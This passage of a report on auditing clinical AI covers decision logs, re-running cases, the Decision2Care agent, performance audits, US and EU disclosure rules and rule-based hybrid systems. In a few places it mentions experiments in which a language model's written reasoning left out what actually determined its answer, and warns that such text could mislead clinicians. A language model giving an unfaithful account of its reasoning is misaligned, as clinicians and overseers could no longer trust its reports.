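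| Outcomes | Later actions and results | Antibiotics at 14:20, no sepsis found |
| Feedback | The user's rating or comments | None |

None of these fields is specifically for the rules around a model, although a changed threshold or muting rule can cancel an alert as easily as a changed model can. *ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for coordinating care, includes in each log entry the version of the care pathway, the options the system rejected, and a code for each reason. It also links the entries in a chain by giving each one a digital fingerprint of earlier data, so altering an old entry creates a detectable mismatch.

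The log must include runs that produced no alert. When the amiodarone alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital stopped appearing, a log of alerts alone would have contained nothing to examine for the affected patients. MedLog creates the record when a run starts, so the record exists even if the model then fails.

The clinician's response is easy to record but hard to interpret. In a pilot with only 15 patients at a Vietnamese hospital, Noori and colleagues logged how staff responded to alerts that patients with tetanus were getting worse. Staff ignored alerts more often for the most severely ill patients. They may have been tired of alerts or already seen that the patient was deteriorating, but the log doesn't show which.

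Logs grow quickly. An intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland, produced 223,840 records for 212 patients in 114 days, or more than 1,000 per patient. Noori and colleagues suggest limiting storage by keeping every detailed trace while a system is new or recently updated, and only a sample after that. A hospital can also protect privacy by storing references to patient data instead of the data themselves. Both measures can make it harder to audit a single case. If the hospital keeps a random one in ten detailed traces, it will lack the trace for about nine in ten disputed cases. A reference to the mixed-up lactate result would lead the reviewer to the corrected value, unless the record system also keeps the original.

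### Why a second run may give a different answer

Even with the right inputs, a re-run can fail to reproduce a recommendation because the vendor has changed the model without notice. A hospital that uses a model over the internet can log the model name it requested and the name returned. *LeakBench* (2026), which tests AI agents that build clinical prediction models, does this and flags any mismatch. It warns that these checks do not establish that the version stayed the same, since a vendor can update a model and keep its name.

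Some models can also give different answers to the same request. At a hospital in San Diego, a language model read patients' notes to answer questions for a report on the quality of sepsis care. Noori and colleagues found that its repeated answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average, but only 88.4% of the time on whether a patient had severe sepsis. A reviewer therefore has to run the original case several times before attributing a new answer to a changed input.

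This randomness can be avoided in at least some systems. When Delaunay (2026) ran several models on a local computer for *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, identical requests gave identical results down to the last digit. Keeping its own copy of a model's parameters also protects a hospital from unannounced updates.

Vendors rarely let customers see a model's code and parameters. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, argue that auditors can get most of the benefit by submitting new cases and seeing the outputs, which they call a black box audit. For a disputed alert, the hospital needs this access to the version that produced it, which the vendor may no longer sell.

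### Decision2Care and its log of every option

A language-model agent's log contains the text the agent wrote and the tests it ordered, but the text may leave out what determined a decision, as the experiments with planted hints showed. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Decision2Care, an agent that makes its decisions without generating text. At each step, ordinary software asks a model called Jev questions with fixed options, such as which action to take next or whether to order a particular test. Jev returns a probability for every option. The software then follows fixed rules, for example by taking the most probable action and ordering any test with a probability of at least 0.5. The log records each question, the patient information available at that point, all the probabilities and the rule the software applied.

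Bao and colleagues tested the system on the records of 546 emergency admissions to a Boston hospital, covering 12 diseases. It made the correct diagnosis in 86.5% of cases, averaged over five runs. An agent that writes text scored 86.1%, 89.9% or 91.7%, depending on which language model it used. The more auditable design was therefore less accurate than the best alternative, although more than half of the gap came from one disease, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder). The system took a median of 2.2 seconds per case, compared with more than 90 for the agent. One run through all 546 cases cost $1.31, so a reviewer can afford to re-run a case many times.

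One patient had abdominal pain shortly after surgeons had removed the gallbladder. From the history alone, Jev gave a probability of 0.89 to cholecystitis (inflammation of the gallbladder) and 0.05 to pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), which was the correct diagnosis. The probability of embolism rose to 0.45 after an abdominal CT scan and to 0.96 after a chest CT scan. A reviewer can see that the chest scan was the decisive result, and that Jev initially rated cholecystitis most likely even though the gallbladder had been removed.

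To find out which information the diagnoses depended on, Bao and colleagues removed one source at a time from each patient's completed chart and asked the agent for the diagnosis again. Lipase and amylase are enzymes that leak into the blood when the pancreas is inflamed. In the 37 pancreatitis cases with enzyme results, removing those results lowered accuracy by 54.1 percentage points, a net loss of 20 correct diagnoses. Removing any other source made no difference to accuracy in pancreatitis. This is good evidence that many of the diagnoses depended on the test that doctors would also rely on. The experiment doesn't show what the agent would have done if the enzyme results had been unavailable from the start, because it might have ordered other tests.

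Jev's answers vary slightly when the same question is repeated, so very small changes in a re-run mean little. When Bao and colleagues repeated questions about treatment with nothing changed, the probability moved by 0.012 on average, and 73 of 3,875 positive decisions (1.9%) crossed the 0.5 threshold.

### Four confident errors

After each work-up, Bao and colleagues also asked Jev how likely its diagnosis was to be correct. Jev's estimate was at least 0.70 in 269 of the 546 admissions, and 265 of those diagnoses were right. All four errors involved the gallbladder, bile ducts or pancreas. In each, the estimate rose from between 0.23 and 0.47 to between 0.72 and 0.85 when a single imaging report arrived. When the researchers removed that report, Jev gave the correct diagnosis in three of the four cases.

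The fourth patient had pancreatitis caused by gallstones. The ultrasound report described the findings as "compatible with acute cholecystitis", and the agent had never ordered a pancreatic enzyme test. Adding the lipase result from the patient's record didn't correct the diagnosis, but it lowered the confidence to 0.62. That is below the 0.70 threshold, so the case would have gone to a clinician for review.

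One of the three corrected errors may not have been an error. The patient had a CT scan the day after an operation to remove the gallbladder, and the report described bleeding in the abdomen. The system diagnosed the bleeding, but the hospital's recorded diagnosis was cholecystitis, the condition that led to the operation. Removing the report made the system's answer match the hospital's, even though nothing suggests that the report was wrong. Re-running a case can identify the input that decided an answer, but someone with medical knowledge still has to judge whether relying on it was a mistake.

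### What the probabilities leave unexplained

Decision2Care's log shows that the chest CT raised the probability of an embolism to 0.96, but not how Jev got that number from the words of the report. The model is opaque, although the rules that act on its probabilities are readable. Commercial services of this type return only probabilities, according to Delaunay, so outsiders can study the models only by changing the inputs and watching the results.

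Delaunay did this with five models of the same type whose parameters are public. Jev was not among them, and the medical cases were short invented notes, so the results suggest what to check in Jev but don't show that it has the same faults.

The models return a "confidence" figure with each multiple-choice answer, which is easy to misread. In four of the five it is

confidence = 1 − *H* / ln *K*

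where *K* is the number of options and *H* = −Σ *p* ln *p* measures how evenly the probabilities *p* are spread over them. Probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043 give a confidence of 0.63. Someone reading a log could easily take this for a 63% chance that the answer is right, but it measures only how concentrated the probabilities are. Decision2Care gets its confidence from a separate yes-or-no question, so it avoids this particular trap. However, Bao and colleagues tested that figure only as a way to rank diagnoses, and haven't established that it is well calibrated.

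An answer can also depend on what else is in the request. When Delaunay added a second question about the same text, the smallest model changed its yes-or-no answer for 11.7% of 900 inputs. A larger model from the same company almost never did, but the largest of the five changed its answer for 16.9% of 450 inputs. Decision2Care sends Jev an average of 233 questions per case in 14 requests, or about 17 at a time. If the other questions in a request also affect Jev's answers, a reviewer who repeats one question on its own may get a different answer from the one in the log. An exact re-run must include the whole request, with the questions in their original order.

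Removing one finding at a time can miss findings that matter, as in the deletion tests of written reasoning. Delaunay told the models to classify a routine medical note as an emergency if it contained either of two code words. In notes with both, deleting each word separately and ranking the words by effect identified 71% of the code words. SHAP, which also tests combinations, identified all of them.

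The pancreatitis test has the same limitation. Removing the imaging reports made no difference, but this could mean either that Jev did not use them or that the enzyme results were sufficient without them. Removing the enzyme results as well would help distinguish these explanations.

### One patient or many

A case audit examines why one patient got a particular output, while a performance audit measures how often the outputs are right and for which patients. Even if the invented model is perfectly calibrated, 60% of its alerts are false, so a single false alert is not evidence of a fault. A good overall record also doesn't rule out an error in the case under review, such as a mixed-up blood sample.

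Some faults are visible only across many patients. The intensive care unit in Bern used MedLog to monitor BEACON, a model that warns staff when a patient's circulation or breathing is about to fail. Noori and colleagues looked at patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, who should have had high scores. Their average predicted risk was 0.18 when the latest lactate test was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old, which would have looked reassuring at the bedside.

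The developers had anticipated this problem, but their test found only a minor effect. They had left out times when a blood pressure or lactate value was missing, which is when results are most likely to be out of date.

Staff can also use logs to confirm what they suspect. Clinicians in Bern complained of frequent alarms just after admission, and the records showed that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour. These early alarms were about as common in patients who remained stable as in those who later deteriorated. The unit therefore stopped sending first-hour alerts to doctors.

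### The medical algorithmic audit

Liu and colleagues describe a procedure for auditing performance, which they adapted from one that Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues had designed for AI in general. It has five stages:

1. **Scoping:** The auditors write down what the system is for and what effect it should have, such as earlier antibiotics for patients with sepsis.
2. **Mapping:** They trace the path from the patient's data to the clinician's action, list what could go wrong, and rank the risks by factors such as severity and frequency.
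3. **Artifact collection:** They gather the data, earlier test results and documentation, and get access to the model if they can.
4. **Testing:** They look for patterns in the errors, compare groups of patients, and try inputs that are likely to make the system fail.
5. **Reflection:** They decide whether the hospital should keep using the system, and on what conditions.

The main aim is to find failure modes, conditions under which the system repeatedly goes wrong. Liu and colleagues also count a correct output as an error if the process behind it was clearly flawed, because the same process is likely to produce wrong outputs later.

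One example is a system that detects hip fractures on X-rays and has an overall error rate of 2.5%. An auditor examined the errors and noticed that many involved abnormal bones or joints. After labelling all such cases in the data, the auditor found an error rate of 50% among them. A routine comparison by age or sex could have missed this, because nobody had previously labelled these cases.

Another of their examples is a model that detects collapsed lungs. Its AUROC was 0.94 on X-rays that showed a chest drain and 0.77 on those without one. A chest drain treats a collapsed lung, so the model did worse on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

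The possible remedies depend on who does the audit. A developer can retrain the model or change its threshold. A hospital usually can't change the model, but it can require a second opinion, exclude some patients or stop using the system. Liu and colleagues suggest that hospitals consider agreeing in advance on a minimum performance level below which they will switch the system off.

Liu and colleagues offer the procedure as guidance and present no evidence that hospitals that follow it harm fewer patients. They also leave open who should do the work, since it requires a combination of clinical and technical skills that few people have. They give access to the full training data a low priority because a system's errors on those data are a poor guide to its errors in use. Auditors then rely on the developer's description of the data to discover a faulty label, such as health cost used as a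 measure of need.

### How many alerts to review

A hospital that wants to know how often its alerts are right has to review enough of them. Suppose it expects a sepsis model to have a positive predictive value of about 12%, and wants to estimate the true figure to within 3 percentage points with 95% confidence. The usual formula is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *n* is the number of alerts, *p* is the expected value, *d* is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the number of standard errors that corresponds to 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.12 and *d* = 0.03, this gives 3.84 × 0.1056 / 0.0009, or about 451 alerts. If 12% of them turn out to be true, the hospital can be fairly confident that the long-run figure is between 9% and 15%. Halving the margin to 1.5 points would take four times as many alerts, about 1,800.

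A sample that is large enough overall may be too small for comparing groups. If a tenth of the 451 alerts concern patients from one minority, the margin of error for that group is more than 9 percentage points. In Bern, the difference in BEACON's AUROC between men and women reached 0.31 in one 18-day period and then fell. Noori and colleagues think the likely reason was the small number of patients.

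The formula also assumes that the alerts are independent, which they aren't if the same patient triggers several. In the extreme case where each patient triggers four alerts that are either all true or all false, the 451 alerts contain no more information than about 113 independent ones, and the margin doubles to 6 points. Reviewing one randomly chosen alert per patient avoids this problem, although the result then describes the average patient with an alert rather than the average alert.

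To measure how many cases of sepsis the model missed, the hospital has to find the patients who had sepsis but triggered no alert. A review of alerts leaves these patients out, and finding them takes far more records because sepsis is uncommon. In the Massachusetts study of Epic's second model, nearly 32,000 hospitalisations included only about 1,000 sepsis cases, enough to estimate sensitivity to within about 3 percentage points.

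## What regulators require to be disclosed

To let people question a recommendation, a regulator can require human-readable logic, an explanation of each output, disclosure of the inputs, or records for reconstructing the case. The main American and European rules mostly require information about data and testing. None of them requires a human-readable model, and only the European Union requires logs. HTI-1 and HTI-5 in the table are American rules for electronic health record software.

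| Rule | Readable logic | Explanation of an output | Inputs and data | Record of each use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US exemption from device regulation | A summary of the method | Yes, in general terms | Yes | No |
| HTI-1, until 28 December 2026 | No | No | Partly | No |
| HTI-5, from 28 December 2026 | No | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, for medical devices from 2 August 2028 | General logic, for authorities | Help with interpreting outputs | Yes | Yes |
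| EU data protection law | No | For solely automated decisions | The patient's own data | No specific duty |

### Four criteria for exemption in the United States

In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can demand evidence that it is safe and effective. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 exempted some decision support. The agency explains how it interprets the exemption in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that is not legally binding. Exempt software must meet all four of these criteria:

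1. It does not process a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

The first two criteria concern the type of data. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but a sensor that measures glucose all day produces a pattern, according to Innolitics' transcript of the guidance, *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). Under the third criterion, the FDA accepts a list of options but not a directive or a specific diagnosis. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules.

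These conditions apply only to vendors seeking an exemption from device regulation. A vendor that doesn't want to show clinicians the basis of its recommendations can accept regulation instead. The FDA then judges the evidence, and clinicians may see less of it.

### What the clinician must be able to review

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that vendors give clinicians several kinds of information. For the invented sepsis alert, they might look like this:

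| Information | Example for the invented alert |
|---|---|
| Intended use, users and patients | Helps ward doctors and nurses recognise sepsis in adults |
| Inputs, how to obtain them and their required quality | Lactate and blood pressure, with units, cut-offs and a maximum age |
| Method | A four-line card, or a neural network trained on past patients |
| Data behind the method | Which hospitals and groups of patients the records came from |
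| Validation | Of every 100 patients with an estimate of 40%, about 40 developed sepsis |
| What is known and unknown about this patient | The lactate result is ten hours old |

A vendor can supply all the information the FDA asks for even if its model is opaque. The FDA wants it "regardless of the complexity of the software", and mentions machine learning as one of the methods a vendor might summarise. It asks for enough detail for the intended user, which does not have to include the model's parameters.

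The FDA comes closest to requiring an explanation of individual outputs in an example about breast screening. The hypothetical software reads a patient's record, including the latest mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. Its vendor discloses the purpose, the intended users, a summary of performance and the size of the training data (100,000 cases from 10 sites). The software still fails the fourth criterion because the vendor doesn't adequately disclose the inputs or show that the development and validation data were independent, and the clinician can't find out which key variables influenced the recommendations.

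A SHAP chart would seem to provide those variables, but the FDA guidance sets no test of whether an explanation is faithful to the model. The SHAP values for the hypothetical alert would probably be acceptable, even though a doctor could easily misread them as the effect of removing each finding. The FDA says only that some developers may need to test usability.

The standard is more concrete for software that relies on published studies. In another example, a program ranks treatments for depression by their results in clinical studies. It fails the standard because doctors can't get the full study reports and the program doesn't identify the studies that best match the patient. By the same reasoning, a language model that bases its advice on a guideline would have to give the doctor access to the guideline itself.

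Developers have always found this criterion difficult, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026). The previous guidance (2022) seemed to require disclosures that were virtually impossible to make, and it was unclear how a vendor could satisfy the FDA without revealing proprietary information.

### Why a sepsis alert is a device anyway

Even with every item in the table, the invented alert would not be exempt. The FDA does not accept that software for urgent decisions can meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation and automation bias is stronger under time pressure. Its examples of devices include software that detects a life-threatening condition, "such as stroke or sepsis", and alerts a health professional. The guidance names no products, but this example appears to cover Epic's sepsis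 alerts too.

The exemption treats the hypothetical alert the same way whether its four risks come from the four-line card or from a million-parameter network, so it gives the vendor of an urgent alert no reason to choose a readable model.

Urgency alone can determine whether the FDA regulates a program. The agency does not intend to regulate a program that predicts future heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. It does intend to regulate the same program if it predicts problems in the next 24 hours. The law firm Covington points out in *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) that the agency hasn't defined "time-critical". Covington also notes that the FDA has moved the restriction on time-critical uses from the third criterion to the fourth without changing its overall approach.

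The exclusion is sensible for an opaque score but cruder for the four-line card, because a nurse can check two values in seconds. But the nurse can't check at the bedside whether 40% is the right figure for such patients, because that takes validation data, which a regulator can examine more easily.

### What HTI-1 made vendors disclose

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but hospitals need certified software for a Medicare programme that affects their payments. In December 2023, ONC issued a rule called HTI-1 (Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability). HHS (2023) said the rule would give clinical users a consistent, baseline set of information about predictive algorithms. At the time, certified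 software supported care at more than 96% of American hospitals.

From January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to come with 31 "source attributes" for that tool, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These covered who built and funded the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, and how well it performed. The requirement also applied to tools the vendor supplied but another company had developed, as ONC's *Decision support interventions* explains. Vendors had to give users access to a plain-language description, on the screen or through a link, and manage the risks of their predictive tools.

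These disclosures could have exposed some, but not all, of the faults that researchers later found in clinical algorithms. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists a tool's output among the required attributes. An honest description of the output of the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would have shown hospitals that it predicted cost, not need. But the input data on the list are demographics, social circumstances and health assessments, so a vendor could apparently have complied without mentioning that its sepsis model used antibiotic orders.

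The attributes also described the tool in general. They neither explained an individual patient's score nor created a record of it.

### How HTI-5 removed the requirement

HHS's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025) proposed on 29 December 2025 to abolish the source attributes. The government announced the final rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026 and published it two days later. The requirements formally end on 28 December 2026, when the rule takes effect. The duty to manage the risks of predictive tools ends on the same day.

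In the rule itself, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC says it wants to remove "burdensome and unnecessary requirements" so that developers have more time for what health care providers need, and it expects this to increase competition. The government estimates that the whole rule will save $1.5 billion in compliance costs (Landi, 2026, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*). For the source attributes, ONC relied on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with them, according to National Law Review.

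The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision support requirements unchanged, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Hospitals and clinicians argued that without standard disclosures, they would have to vet AI themselves (Legal 500, *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched*, 2026). ONC removed 14 of its 60 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed, but it still abolished the source attributes.

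Commenters also warned that vendors might charge extra for functions the rule no longer required. ONC replied that customers were probably already paying for these functions, and that separate charges would make the price visible. In its own analysis, ONC assumes that developers will invest their savings rather than lower their prices (Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026)).

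Clinicians rarely read the attributes, but that is a weak reason to abolish them. Doctors have little use for a description of the training data, but the people who decide whether a hospital should buy the tool need one, because they usually can't see the training records. Hospitals can still demand this information in their contracts, though this is probably easier for a large health system than for a small rural hospital. ONC has said it may address AI oversight again in a later rule.

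### The FDA's paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. FDA (2026) creates no new duties but invites comments on how to assess the risks of these devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The agency thinks they may carry risks that other software and AI devices don't. Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's centre for medical devices, described the consultation as the start of a transparent process that could become a model for other countries.

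It is hard to say what counts as the basis of a language model's recommendation. The January guidance doesn't settle this, and Covington lists AI among the subjects it doesn't address. In the experiments with planted hints, a model's written reasoning often left out what had determined its answer. Such reasoning can still appear to meet the fourth criterion, because a model can easily write a page about the patient's own findings. If the FDA accepted written reasoning as the basis without testing its faithfulness, a vendor could meet the criterion with text that misleads the clinician.

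### When the EU's AI Act reaches medical devices

The main duties in the European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, apply to "high-risk" systems. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess the device. The Medical Device Regulation requires this assessment for most software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, so a sepsis alert would be high-risk.

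The high-risk duties do not apply to medical devices yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2027, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed them by a year because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| Already | The Medical Device Regulation; the AI Act's bans on certain practices; a duty to support staff's understanding of AI |
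| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as emergency patient triage |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for medical devices |

The same regulation moved machinery to a lighter regime, in which most AI requirements will come from machinery law. Medical devices stay under the full Act, but the European Commission can now limit individual duties where device law already gives equivalent protection. Some duties may therefore never apply in their present form to medical devices.

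If a vendor has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the duties begin, it can keep selling that system without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. For example, a vendor could put the invented alert on the market in July 2028 and sell it unchanged for years. The Act as adopted in 2024 set a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which might include some public hospitals. The 2026 regulation does not specify whether retraining a system on new patients counts as a significant change, although retraining can alter its recommendations substantially.

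### Logs, instructions and human oversight

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act with the changes marked. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the article lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. It doesn't require a sepsis alert's log to include the lactate value, the model version or what was on the screen. Unless the technical standards require such details, a log could comply without containing enough information for anyone to re-run the case.

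Articles 19 and 26 require vendors and hospitals to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If a family complains after seven months, the log may no longer exist, unless other law requires the hospital to keep it longer.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the system to be transparent enough for the hospital using it to interpret its outputs. The instructions must describe the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups and the specifications for its input data. The vendor must also describe any features that help to explain an output "where applicable", which does not clearly oblige it to build such features.

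The vendor must describe the system's general logic and main design choices in technical documentation and keep it available for the authorities. The Act gives hospitals no right to see this documentation, so a hospital that wants to know why the developers chose a particular label has to ask the vendor.

Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its outputs, stay aware of automation bias and override the system. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign this oversight to competent people and to ensure that the input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls them. This data requirement is the closest any of these rules comes to an input audit, but it doesn't cover timeliness, and a ten-hour-old lactate result can trigger a false alert even though it is relevant to sepsis.

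### Explanations for individual patients

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that harm them. They can ask the organisation that made the decision what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right covers only the uses listed in Annex III, so it does not apply to a system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. A patient in an emergency department could use the right if a triage system had put them at the back of the queue, but a ward patient treated after a sepsis alert generally could not.

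The start date of this right is also unclear. The 2026 regulation postpones the sections that define high-risk systems and set out the duties of vendors and hospitals. Article 86 is in another part of the Act, but it depends on the postponed definition, so patients may not be able to rely on it before December 2027.

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation already entitles patients to a copy of the personal data a hospital holds about them, which should include items such as a stored lactate value or a 40% risk score. Patients can also have wrong data corrected. Article 15 also gives them a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision is based solely on automated processing and significantly affects them.

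That last right normally doesn't apply when a doctor examines the patient and then decides on treatment. But the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *SCHUFA* (2023) that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. If courts extended this reasoning to hospitals, an alert could count as an automated decision on a ward where staff give antibiotics whenever it appears.

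In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), another case about credit scoring, the court explained what patients in that position could ask for. A company has to explain, in terms the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data. Handing over a complex formula doesn't satisfy this duty. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to an authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

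Because the explanation must describe what the company "actually applied", a plausible account of the score would not be enough. Of these rules, this one comes closest to requiring faithfulness. The court also suggested that it may be sufficient to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which is what a counterfactual explanation does.

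## Whether added rules reduce opacity or move it

No regulator described above requires a readable model, but many developers add readable logic to an opaque one anyway. Jiménez-Ruiz and 24 co-authors argue for such "neurosymbolic" systems in a white paper, *Neurosymbolic AI in Medicine* (2026). Neural networks can handle scans and free text but don't explain their predictions, while written rules are transparent but hard to maintain and bad at unstructured input. A system that combines the two, they argue, can learn from data and still be transparent and controllable.

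How transparent it is depends on where the rules sit. The invented sepsis alert could combine rules with an opaque model in four ways.

| Design | The invented alert built this way | Readable step | Opaque step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules check a model's output | A network estimates the risk and suggests an antibiotic, and a rule blocks drugs the patient is allergic to | The allergy check | The risk and the choice of drug |
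| A model extracts facts for rules to decide on | A language model finds lactate and blood pressure in the notes, and the four-line card gives the risk | The card | How the model read the notes |
| Rules explain another program's result | A network gives 40%, and rules then list the findings and recommend a blood culture | The list and the advice | How the network arrived at 40% |
| A language model writes the rules | A language model writes the four-line card, and the hospital runs the card without it | The card | Why the card has those numbers |

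Each version still has an opaque step. If that step matters as much as the original model did, the added rules have only moved the opacity.

### Rules that check a model's output

The simplest design leaves the model unchanged and filters its output. In *From engineering principles to healthcare practice*, Domingues (2026) added "clinical guardrails", rules that enforce guidelines and safety limits, to data-driven models for cancer and intensive care. The rate of contraindicated recommendations, those that are unsafe for the particular patient, fell from 18% to 6%. Domingues calls this a 78% reduction in guideline violations, but a fall from 18% to 6% is a 67% reduction. The remaining 6% presumably involved dangers that the rules didn't cover or that the patient's data didn't show.

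A reader can see why a guardrail blocked a recommendation, but when a recommendation passes, the reader learns only that it broke no rule, not why the model produced it.

*Medi-Gemma* (Quadri, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes a wound-care system whose rules check a language model's text. One rule searches for words such as "pus" or "crepitus" (crackling from gas under the skin) and assigns the highest matching level of risk. Another replaces any answer containing a banned phrase with a safety warning. Both rules are easy to read, but they match words, not meaning. If the search is as simple as it appears, the phrase "no crepitus" would put a patient in the critical category, and dangerous advice in unlisted wording would get through. Quadri and colleagues tested the system on representative tasks to confirm that each component worked, but this doesn't measure how often such errors happen.

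Another readable rule in the same system replaces missing measurements with zero for a dashboard, so an unmeasured wound gets the same area as a healed one, 0 cm².

The system also answers questions about groups of patients, such as their average healing rate. A language model writes the code for these calculations, although Quadri and colleagues describe this part of the system as deterministic. The arithmetic will be exact, but it still depends on the model whether the code calculates what the clinician asked for. A programmer could check this by reading the code.

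### A model that extracts facts for rules

*Uncertainty Reasoning with Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model a narrower job. In the paper's example, a 58-year-old smoker has chest heaviness that comes on when climbing stairs and eases with rest. The language model turns the doctor's note into separate facts, such as chest pain, exertion, smoking and a normal troponin (a blood test for heart damage), then checks them against the note in a second pass. A program in Prolog, a language for logical rules, applies diagnostic rules to the facts and ranks stable angina first, with a score of 0.72. If a cardiologist thinks the pain is atypical and lowers its weight, the score drops to 0.55 and the system recommends a treadmill test instead of angiography.

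Fan and colleagues compared the system with GPT-4o, the model it uses to extract symptoms. The table shows how often the top-ranked diagnosis was correct.

| Cases | GPT-4o alone | Rules with exact matching only | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated patient descriptions | 39.0% | 37.4% | 44.8% |
| Online medical consultations | 48.6% | 32.6% | 42.0% |
| Hospital records | 53.3% | Not reported | 57.2% |

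The full system did better than GPT-4o where symptoms were clearly described and worse on the messy online consultations. It also did better than exact rules, but only by adding weights and probabilities, which are harder to check than the facts themselves. A doctor can check the note for chest pain but can't look up whether 0.8 is the right weight for it, since that number depends partly on how the model interprets words like "mild" and partly on how closely the whole note resembles past cases.

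The language model also proposes diagnostic rules, although Fan and colleagues elsewhere describe the rules as manually curated, so it is unclear how many the model wrote. It then generates the "proof tree" that shows the clinician how the system reached a diagnosis. This is a strange choice, because a Prolog program can record exactly which rules it applied, and the system could show the clinician that record instead.

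The reported error rate for extracted symptoms is low, between 0.65% and 1.28%. But GPT-4o checked its own extractions, so its check may have missed whatever the extraction missed.

### Rules that explain another program's diagnosis

*Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning* (Das, Sil and Sarkar, 2026) describes a system whose rules run only after another program has made its diagnosis. That program compares a patient's findings with a knowledge graph, which is a network of linked medical facts, and calculates several scores for each disease. It then sorts patients into two groups with K-means clustering, which puts each patient in the group whose average is closest. The rules turn the results into a list of facts, conclusions and recommendations, with a source for each. For example, they can recommend a dengue test that the patient has not yet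 had, or an urgent review of a patient with a warning sign.

Everything from the scores onwards is readable, and the whole engine has only six kinds of reasoning step and seven rules for confirmatory tests. The trace doesn't show why a patient ended up in one group and not the other. K-means calculates the groups from the patients it receives. If the program runs it separately on each dataset, the same patient could get a different diagnosis depending on the other patients in the dataset, and the rules would accept either diagnosis.

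Das and colleagues ran the engine on 11,289 patients and three diseases (dengue, malaria and influenza), which produced 33,867 traces. They checked, among other things, that the numbers matched the original program's and that each piece of knowledge had a source. Pass rates ranged from 99.29% to 100%. Das and colleagues say that these checks test structure and don't establish that the medicine is right or that patients benefit.

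A smaller experiment better shows the value of the rules. The engine distinguishes between findings that were not measured, were only partly recorded, or were measured but don't point to the disease. Das and colleagues treated all three kinds as missing in 90 traces from 30 patients. The scores stayed the same, but the recommendations changed in 20 traces. In ten of those, the engine no longer counted haemoconcentration (abnormally concentrated blood, a warning sign in dengue) as observed, and it recommended rest and fluids instead of urgent review. By replaying the rules, the researchers could trace every change to a specific condition, which would be very hard to do in a neural network.

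The engine still depends on accurate inputs. If the data wrongly mark a test as done, the engine won't recommend it. Das and colleagues acknowledge this and note that finding such errors would require checking the source records.

### Rules written by a language model

*Medical Heuristic Learning* describes a system in which a language model writes the rules and then has no further role. The model receives summary statistics from the training data and thresholds it has suggested on medical grounds. It writes a first set of rules as a Python program, then makes small changes after it is given examples of patients the program got wrong. After several rounds, software selects the version that did best on separate validation data.

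When only ten patients were available for training, the rules had F1 scores of 0.623 for depression and 0.685 for an intensive care task. CORELS, an algorithm that learns rule lists from data alone, scored 0.411 and 0.520. With more data, some opaque models scored higher than the rules.

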